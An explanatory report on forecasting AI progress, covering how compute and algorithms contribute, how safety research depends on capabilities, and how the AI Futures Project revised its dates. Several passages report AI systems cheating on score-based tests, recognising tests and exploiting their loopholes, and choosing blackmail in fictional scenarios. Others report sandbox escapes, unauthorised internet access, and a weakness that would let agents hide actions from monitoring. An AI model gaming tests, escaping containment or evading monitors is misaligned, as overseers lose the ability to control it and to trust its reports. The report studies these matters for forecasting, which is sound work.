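A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate of algorithmic progress depends on k. Frontier capability on this scale has grown by about 0.55 a year. Suppose compute grew 4.5-fold a year, which adds 1.5 to its natural logarithm. With a k of 0.20, compute accounts for 0.30 of the growth, and algorithms must have improved about 3.5-fold a year to account for the other 0.25. With a k of 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18, and algorithms must have improved about 22-fold a year to account for the other 0.37. Because a higher k implies slower algorithmic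 progress, a forecaster should not combine a high estimate of compute's contribution with a high estimate of algorithmic progress.

The division between compute and algorithms matters mainly when compute growth changes, because the total stays at 0.55 if both trends continue. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, capability growth falls to 0.40 with the higher k and 0.46 with the lower one. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, capability growth falls to about 0.28 for either value of k. In this example, a forecaster would gain more from learning whether algorithmic progress depends on compute than from a better estimate of past progress.

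Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithmic progress is the same at every scale, and did not have enough data to test this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, there is no single yearly rate of progress to estimate.

### One report about chip supply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 70% chance that compute will keep growing by a factor of 4 each year and a 30% chance that growth will drop to a factor of 2. The forecaster then reads that a major chip factory will open two years late. This news is three times as probable if compute growth is about to drop, so the odds of continued growth fall from 7:3 to 7:9, a probability of 44%. The forecast for annual compute growth, averaged on a logarithmic scale, falls from a factor of 3.2 to 2.7.

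How much the algorithm forecast changes depends on the model. In the table, algorithms improve threefold each year if compute growth continues. The middle row shows a model in which half of that growth rate comes from growth in experimental compute and half from growth in research labour.

| Model of algorithmic progress | Long-run growth if compute slows | Forecast before the report | Forecast after |
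|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |
| Half from compute, half from labour | 2.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Entirely from compute | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |

A forecaster who gives the three models equal weight should lower the forecast for algorithmic progress from 2.8x to 2.6x a year. These are long-run rates, so most of the reduction belongs in the later years of the forecast.

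If innovations pay off mainly at scale, developers with smaller training runs also get less out of the algorithms they already have. Measured efficiency relative to an old reference model then grows more slowly right away, even before research slows.

In the frontier-experiments model, a chip shortage would not necessarily slow algorithmic progress, even though compute and labour are complements. If a company cuts training and research compute by the same proportion, it can still run the same number of frontier experiments, because its frontier models are smaller too. Progress slows only if the company cuts research compute by a larger proportion than training compute. News about how companies divide their chips could therefore matter as much to forecasts of algorithmic progress as news about the total supply.

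Which row of the table applies also depends on why compute slows. If a factory is delayed, companies still have money to hire researchers or buy better data, which favours the middle row. If investors have lost interest in AI, hiring will probably slow as well, and the last row becomes the better guide even if labour is important.

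## How safety research depends on AI capabilities

Suppose an AI developer announces a model that is much better than forecasters expected. This gives forecasters reasons to predict that safety methods will be ready earlier, and reasons to predict that they will be ready later. The model may speed up safety research by doing some of it. It may also cause delays, because it may be harder to test and building it may have used chips and engineers that safety teams needed. A forecaster should estimate these effects separately, because they partly cancel and a single correlation between capabilities and safety would hide them.

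### AI systems that do safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten known faults in language models. The faults included lying under pressure, obeying disguised harmful requests, and giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy).

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open model, and got back scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results, but could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

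share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. That is too little to explain the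 65-point difference on deception, but the agents' chance to test and revise their ideas could explain much of it.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This test matters most for forecasting because developers will need to use existing models to make stronger ones safe. However, the audit covered only the ten faults the data was meant to fix, and the early version had already had some safety training.

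The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to win might manipulate the tests. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. The first version, published in August, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

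### Safety work that is harder to automate

The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was quick and a program could score it. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

AI could speed up both capability and safety research and still widen the gap between them. Suppose a dangerous capability needs six more years of research and the matching safety method needs nine. A new model then triples the speed of work that is easy to check, which accounts for 5 of the capability's 6 years but only 4.5 of the safety method's 9. If the rest continues at the old speed, the capability arrives in 5/3 + 1, or about 2.7 years, and the safety method in 4.5/3 + 4.5, or 6 years. The forecaster should move the safety date three years earlier,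 but the gap between the two dates has grown from 3 to about 3.3 years.

Automated research can also seem to succeed when it has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case in which the results contain serious errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice, even though nobody sabotages the work. The developers then wrongly believe that the next model is safe. This is more dangerous than knowing that they haven't found a solution, and it would mislead anyone who forecasts safety from the developers' reports.

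### Safety scores that follow capability

A better model often scores higher on safety benchmarks even without any new safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined chat models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

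| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
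| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

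The Brier score has the same problem when researchers use it to compare models of different ability. It measures more than calibration, so its correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

If a benchmark follows capability this closely, a forecaster can predict its future scores from the trend in compute. But a higher score then gives almost no information beyond the fact that the model is more capable, so treating it as separate evidence of safety progress would count the same evidence twice. The negative correlations are harder to interpret. With only about 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 is barely distinguishable from zero. The WMDP result is nearly true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more that is useful for weapons.

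Later studies support the warning about confusing safety with capability, but also show how much the correlation between them varies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on a popular public leaderboard. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model judged correctly correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at 0.16 among twenty.

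Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the trade-off disappeared when they had 18 models. Among random groups of seven drawn from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a forecaster should be wary of any safety trend based on a handful of models.

### No common unit for safety

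Training compute can be compared across developers and years because it has a physical unit, but safety has no agreed equivalent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts making models pursue their developers' goals, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them as safety research. Progress in one of these areas does not necessarily mean progress in the others.

Safety benchmarks often disagree even when they are supposed to test the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability generally ranked models similarly. But tests of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same property. The tests may still be sound, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate properties. If it does, a forecast that "bias will halve by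 2028" has no definite meaning.

Spending on safety research is easier to measure than progress. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI. But a pledge is only a plan, and even a fully funded programme may find nothing.

The need for safety work also grows with capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track the automation of AI research, distinguishes the capacity for oversight, the demand for it and the oversight achieved. A company could double its ability to supervise its models and still fall behind if the models do four times as much work.

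Forecasters can partly correct for this by measuring safety relative to capability. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 72 while a capability index rises by 10 points. If earlier models gained one safety point for each capability point, the forecaster should have expected 10 of the 12 points, and only 2 are extra progress. This method requires a stable relationship between safety and capability across earlier models, which Wang and colleagues' results suggest will often be missing. A forecaster will usually do better with a narrower question, such as whether a company's monitors will catch 99% of simulated escape attempts by its strongest model.

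### Competition for compute

Safety researchers need chips to run their experiments, just as capability researchers do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. In the model, an AI system that can automate coding takes 18 months to develop into one that outperforms top experts.

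Extra safety research delays capabilities only if its compute comes from capability research rather than from customers. In the model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so a small transfer causes little delay. Moving 5 percentage points of compute from capability to safety research doubles the safety share but delays the final system by only about 0.6 months. Moving 25 points, half the capability share, delays it by about 4 months.

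A delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also leaves the company exposed for longer to the risks of the models it already has. Gan estimates that taking compute from customers, and using more of it early, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures come from assumptions about the danger, not from data. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

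A forecaster who reads that a company has doubled its safety compute should find out where the compute came from before changing the forecast for capabilities. The same applies to staff, because transferring engineers from the capability team to safety slows capability work, while hiring new people does not. Some safety research also improves capabilities, which would offset part of the delay.

### Methods that weaken as models improve

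Testing may become less reliable as models get better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

A passed test is weaker evidence that a safety method works when the model is better at recognising tests. As an invented example, suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and a model passes the test 95% of the time if the method works. If the method has failed, an older model still passes 30% of the time, while a newer one, better at recognising tests, passes 60% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 for the older model and 1.6 for the newer one, so the same result raises the forecast to 76% with the older model but only 61% with the newer one.

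Behaviour can also get worse as models become more capable. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that those with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). However, Chen and colleagues' training methods did carry over to larger models. Those models were still small by current standards, so the result is limited evidence about whether such methods would work on the strongest systems.

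### A race between two dates

Many people care less about either date than about which comes first. Suppose a forecaster expects a safety method three years after the dangerous capability it is meant to control. Each date has a standard deviation of four years, and normal curves describe the uncertainty. If the correlation between the dates is r, the standard deviation of the gap is

√(4² + 4² − 2 × r × 4 × 4)

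The standard deviation of the gap is 5.7 years if the dates are independent and 2.5 years if their correlation is 0.8. Safety comes first if the gap is negative, which requires it to be more than three years smaller than expected. The table gives the chance that safety comes first, both for this expected order and for the reverse.

| Correlation | Safety comes first if expected 3 years later | Safety comes first if expected 3 years earlier |
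|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 88% |

When safety is expected to arrive after capabilities, positive correlation between the two dates lowers the chance that safety arrives first. Breakthroughs and setbacks that move both dates rarely change their order, so safety can arrive first only through good luck that capabilities don't share, and correlation makes that less likely. For the same reason, correlation raises the chance when safety is expected first. If the expected dates are equal, the chance is 50% at any correlation.

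The fact that capabilities and safety move together is therefore not reassuring in itself. AI systems that do safety research improve the odds if they shorten the expected gap. If they only make both kinds of research faster or slower together, whichever is already ahead is more likely to stay ahead.

### Pauses after incidents

Incidents create a feedback loop in which a more capable model does something dangerous, its developer slows down, and safety work gets time to catch up. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

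That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI says it used its strongest models for these tests, so better capabilities also helped the safety work.

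The outside evidence is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

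Incidents like these should change a safety forecast in two ways. They suggest that existing safeguards are worse than people thought, which moves the forecast date later, and they prompt more safety work, which moves it earlier. An 11-day pause makes little difference, because closing a three-year gap would take about a hundred such pauses, even if safety research continued at full speed and competitors paused too.

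A long pause could matter much more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an incident delays the dangerous capability by two years while safety research continues as before. The chance that safety comes first then rises from 12% to 23% if the two dates have a correlation of 0.8, but only from 30% to 36% if they are independent. A two-year delay helps less when it comes from a slowdown in all AI research. In that case, a correlation of 0.8 implies that safety will be 1.6 years late as well, and the expected gap shrinks only from 3 years to 2.6.

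Even a deliberate pause can slow safety research if researchers depend on the models it affects. If the two-year pause also delayed safety research by one year, the chance that safety comes first would be 17% instead of 23%. OpenAI's September pause covered both training and internal use of its frontier models, so some of its safety researchers may have lost time.

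## How forecasters revised their dates for advanced AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly publishes revised forecasts and explains what changed. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each give a median, the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened.

Their forecasts cover three milestones. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is defined similarly, with human researchers in place of software engineers. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

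| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder moved slightly earlier between April and August. The table shows a later date for him in August only because that entry is for a harder milestone.

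In 2025 the group had instead been moving toward later dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

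### Why dates can move in opposite directions

Two forecasters can read the same news and move their dates in opposite directions if they are forecasting different events. A Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" requires a single publicly announced system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and an Atari game. A forecaster impressed by progress in coding could still move that date later if no developer had run the tests.

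Forecast dates also move as time passes. If an event has a constant hazard, the median wait is always the same, so every month without the event moves the median date a month later. A forecast that extrapolates a trend should keep the same date as long as the trend continues. Someone who said "mid-2028" in April and again in August had cut the expected wait from about 27 months to 23. That would be a real change of mind if they assumed a constant hazard, but not if they were extrapolating a trend.

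A forecast can also change because its assumptions change. In August, AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had left them out. As a hypothetical example, suppose an automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. The overall forecast is 42.5%. Assuming no slowdown raises it to 50% without any new evidence.

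Forecasters with different priors can revise their dates by similar amounts and still disagree. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates by about a year and a half and remained about two years apart. A group's average can also change because its membership changes. Brendan Halstead first published his own forecasts with the group in August. He thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Including him could have changed the group's average that month even if nobody else had revised their forecast.

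### What changed in April

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists four main changes to the inputs. The group switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

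To see roughly how much each change matters, suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and grows exponentially, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Time horizon needed | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for three-quarters of the reduction. (The group's model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up.) Lifland's revision also suggests that the doubling time was the main factor, since he moved his forecast at least as far as Kokotajlo did and the update mentions no change to his required time horizon.

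Of the four changes, only the results for the new AI models were plainly news about AI. Version 1.1 was a new way of measuring, and the lower requirement was a revision of the forecasters' model. The forecasters changed the doubling time partly in response to Version 1.1 and the new results, and partly after reanalysing the old data. Counting the four changes as four pieces of evidence for earlier dates would therefore be a mistake.

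Kokotajlo could easily have counted the evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 twice. The model's measured time horizon supported a shorter doubling time, and he also lowered the requirement because the model impressed him. Making both changes is fine if he saw something the measurement had missed, such as an ability to recover from its own mistakes. But if the model impressed him mainly because it could complete long tasks, he was using the same fact to justify both changes.

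The group also gave some weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner. It argued that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some researchers do expect it must be some evidence in favour. The logic is sound, but the evidence may be very weak. For example, if the probability that such researchers exist is 99% when an automated coder is coming by 2029 and 90% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1.

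### Undoing an update

When METR replaces or corrects a measurement, as it did in March 2026, forecasters need to remove the effect of the old figure before they use the new one. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of an automated coder before 2029. A METR result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises this to 46%, and an independent report with a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 56%. METR then corrects its result, which lowers that result's ratio to 1.4. The forecaster divides the current odds by 2 and multiplies them by 1.4, which gives a 47% chance.

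This is only possible if the forecaster has kept a list of the items and their ratios. Without one, the correction looks like new bad news, and the forecaster has to guess its strength. Someone who remembers only the current 56% might lower it slightly or return to 30%, which would also discard the second report.

A small correction to recent data can have a large effect on a distant date. Suppose the time horizon has doubled three times in a year and needs 11 more doublings, which would take 44 months at that rate. A correction then lowers the latest measurement by 20% but leaves the one from a year ago unchanged. Reaching the target now takes another third of a doubling, which adds about a month. The trend is also slower, with a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4. Together, the two effects lengthen the wait to about 51 months. The forecaster therefore has to revise the doubling time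 along with the latest data point, and reconsider any other judgement that relied on the old figure.

### Three methods with a common cause

By August, the group had become dissatisfied with using only time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need, and the forecasters disagree about how much the growth in time horizons will speed up. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

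The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

doublings needed = log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 4.2

wait = 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

This puts the arrival of the automated coder at about May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff survey in April suggested an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would delay it to 2030.

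The growth rate is also uncertain. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate, partly out of deference to colleagues. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic survey of how staff use its models and concluded it was weak evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Timing the work directly is also difficult because many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task harder to interpret (METR, *February 2026 Progress Report*, 2026).

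Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. The methods use different measurements, but they are far from independent because they all extrapolate the same growth in AI capabilities. The revenue method, for example, relies on revenue having grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute growth slows, as in the scenario by Whitfill and colleagues, the dates from all three methods will move later.

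Revenue also pays for compute, which links the revenue method even more closely to the other two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in 2026.

The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

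Suppose each of the three methods has a standard deviation of two years and any two have a correlation of 0.7. Together they are then equivalent to only 1.25 independent methods, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 years, compared with 1.2 if they were independent. The group's model mostly avoids this problem because it takes a weighted mixture of the three forecasts, which doesn't become narrower when they agree. Only the extra confidence Kokotajlo added depends on the methods being independent, and he added very little.

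### One report in November

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

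Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

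Sound forecasts sometimes change a lot at once, but a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is a reason to doubt the model as well as to change its forecast.

Lifland and colleagues kept the August model but selected only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November was slower than the rise in most of the selected histories. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

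Selecting histories in this way treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR's estimate was very uncertain. To use invented numbers, if the August model gave a speed-up of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and METR's figure of 1.7 had a standard deviation of 0.3, weighting the two by their precision would give about 1.4. A forecaster who trusts the model should therefore expect a smaller speed-up than METR estimated, and one who doesn't trust the model should be wary of the February date.

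The other weakness is that the selected histories were unusual from the start. In the typical one, AI systems in September 2026 were already as good as a median human researcher at choosing which experiments to run. If something missing from the model caused the acceleration, the selection would still favour these histories because they are the only ones that fit. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusions.

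### How many people had new evidence

Other forecasters also changed their views that month, but they were largely reacting to the same report. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She works at METR, though she did not work on the report or see the unredacted version, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her, Kokotajlo, and her husband, Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board. Their alarm deserves some weight because each of them judged the evidence separately, but a reader who has already counted METR's report should not update again in full for each of them.

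Outsiders cannot check much of that report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones thought the report was "missing too much".

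Some of the news had also been available earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document six weeks before. For someone who had already counted that estimate, the report mostly added results from unreleased models, which raised a later estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. He made only minor changes himself. His post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that many people were making updates they should have made months before.

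That is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored the earlier estimate. But an outside investigation is stronger evidence than a company's claim about itself, even when the two reach similar conclusions, so some further change was justified.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

None of the three milestones has happened, so nobody can yet score the medians. The group has instead compared actual events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In April, it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

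Faster progress explains only part of the rise from 65%. The group had dropped some old predictions from the comparison and begun to estimate uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began, which made that measure lag further behind. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the August figure, since one measure can be ahead while the average is behind, but someone who read only the two headlines would think progress had more than caught up.

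The more specific predictions had mixed results. AI Futures Project considered the scenario's early-2026 section on coding automation very accurate. The scenario also predicted that Chinese models would trail the leading American ones by six months, which AI Futures Project thought was about right because its own comparison gave a gap of about seven. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how much the public would care about AI.

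*Introducing AI 2027* rates Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, highly, although the reviewer had helped with AI 2027 and so was not a neutral judge. Among the errors it lists, some events came earlier than the scenario predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. A predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened.

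Forecasters also learn from narrower mistakes. Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had correctly expected a longer horizon, but only by a factor of about 4. An error that large amounts to more than two doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about nine months if the horizon doubles every four months.

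Newer forecasts can't show whether older ones were accurate, because the forecast events have not happened yet. Lifland's model at the time of *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a milestone similar to the automated coder, but he chose a median of 2030. In August, he was glad he had, because he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027. By that new view, the model's date had been closer than his.

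The group's record therefore contains very few independent outcomes. Benchmark scores, coding uplift and revenue all rise when AI improves quickly, so a scenario that gets the general pace right will do well on all of them. Chip exports, Chinese policy and public opinion are more independent tests, but there are only a handful of them, which is also too few for the movement test.

More revisions won't necessarily make the dates more precise. AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average, but says the uncertainty could easily increase. If progress slows, the plausible dates spread over many more years, partly because compute and research staff are expected to grow more slowly later on. If developers deliberately slow down, the condition attached to the November forecasts won't be met, and nobody will be able to score them.
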